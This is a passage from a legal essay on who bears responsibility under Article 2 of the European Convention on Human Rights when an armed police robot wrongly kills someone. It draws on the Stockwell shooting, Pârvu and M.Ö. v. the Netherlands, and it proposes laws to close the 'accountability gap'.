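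The officers' memories were unreliable too. Both first said de Menezes had worn a bulky jacket, which the station's cameras disproved. Investigators can only question an officer about such a discrepancy, but they could rerun a robot's software on the same recorded inputs. They could change one thing at a time, such as the hand movement, the man's skin colour or the firing threshold, and see whether the software still gave the command to fire. This would be much better evidence than testimony, provided the police had kept the exact version of the software and it always gave the same output for the same inputs.

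However, a replay may not explain the error. Investigators might learn that the estimate jumped from 20% to 95% when he turned his head, but not what in the training caused the jump. Human Rights Watch objects that AI weapons may reach their decisions through such "black box" processes.

The system's opacity matters less for deciding whether the killing was lawful than for working out who was at fault. To judge necessity, a court mainly needs to know what the man was doing and what else police could have tried. But if nobody can tell whether bad data, a badly chosen threshold or a faulty camera caused the error, nobody can say whose conduct to examine or show that a correction has worked. The state should then withdraw the system, because it could not show that it had taken adequate steps to prevent another death.

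Some machine decisions seem opaque only because information about them is kept secret. In *Pârvu*, a prosecutor relied on the fact that the police's operational procedures were classified. A Romanian court replied that investigators had to examine them anyway, with the appropriate clearance. Investigators did not request the manual for the type of pistol used until 2018, nine years after the shooting. A manufacturer's claims of trade secrecy could cause similar delays, so police should secure access for investigators in the purchase contract.

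### The accountability gap

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would create an "accountability gap". An operator might escape criminal liability when a machine they could not understand acts unpredictably, and victims would face legal obstacles in suing the developers. Its report says that the right to a remedy obliges states to prosecute gross violations of human rights and provide reparations.

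A state's responsibility does not depend on convicting anyone. In *Pârvu*, Romania violated the right to life even though prosecutors closed the case against the officer five times and no court convicted him. Article 2 gives families no right to a prosecution, let alone a conviction. A government therefore could not avoid responsibility by blaming the robot.

The gap is not new. After the Stockwell shooting, prosecutors thought no single officer's conduct was bad enough for gross negligence manslaughter, and English law did not allow them to add together the failings of several people. They instead prosecuted the Metropolitan Police as an employer under health and safety law, alleging nineteen failings. The jury convicted the force in 2007, and it had to pay a £175,000 fine and £385,000 in costs. The jury added that Commander Cressida Dick, who was in charge that morning, bore no "personal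 culpability".

López Guerra (2016), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge López Guerra*, disagreed with the majority, starting from the absence of individual responsibility. A machine would make this problem worse, since it would remove the people who fired and spread the remaining failings among a police force, a software company and a testing laboratory. A fine on a police force also comes from public money and may do little to deter an engineer.

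A Dutch case raises the question of what a state owes a victim when it admits that police broke the law but prosecutes nobody. *M.Ö. v. the Netherlands* (2019), a summary that the European Court of Human Rights sent to the parties, describes how two officers followed a car reported stolen in May 2017. The driver stopped, reversed into the police car and drove off. The officers fired eight shots, and one bullet narrowly missed the driver's head. The Court of Appeal of The Hague held that the officers had not acted in legitimate self-defence and that the force was unlawful, but did not consider it opportune to prosecute them.

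The European Court of Human Rights asked the parties whether that ruling amounted to an acknowledgement that the police had breached Article 2, and whether the driver had received sufficient redress without a prosecution. It disposed of the case on 13 October 2026. The Court's *Article 2*, a page of recent case law, lists the result as a decision but does not give the outcome. The Court normally finds violations in judgments and uses decisions to reject complaints or strike them out, so the driver probably did not win. Even then, the Court may not have approved of the failure to prosecute, because complaints can also fail on procedural grounds.

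A government might deal with a robot's mistake in the same way, by admitting the shot was unlawful, paying compensation and charging nobody. But the Dutch authorities could have prosecuted the officers and chose not to, whereas after a robot's mistake there might be nobody the law allowed the government to charge.

That could put the state in breach for a separate reason. In *Armani Da Silva* the Court said that national courts must not let life-endangering offences go unpunished, and that "institutional deficiencies" in a country's criminal justice system can violate Article 2. It had found such a deficiency in Bulgaria, where the structure of the prosecution service made it practically impossible to investigate the chief prosecutor independently. A lawyer could argue that a state creates a similar deficiency if it arms machines but has no law for punishing anyone who designs or deploys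 them recklessly. No court has considered this argument either.

Legislatures could close much of the accountability gap before police buy armed robots. They could require a named official to approve each firing threshold, and make it a crime to conceal failed tests or to send a robot into a kind of situation it wasn't approved for. Prosecutors would then have to prove what a person knew and did, which is possible even if nobody can explain why the robot fired.
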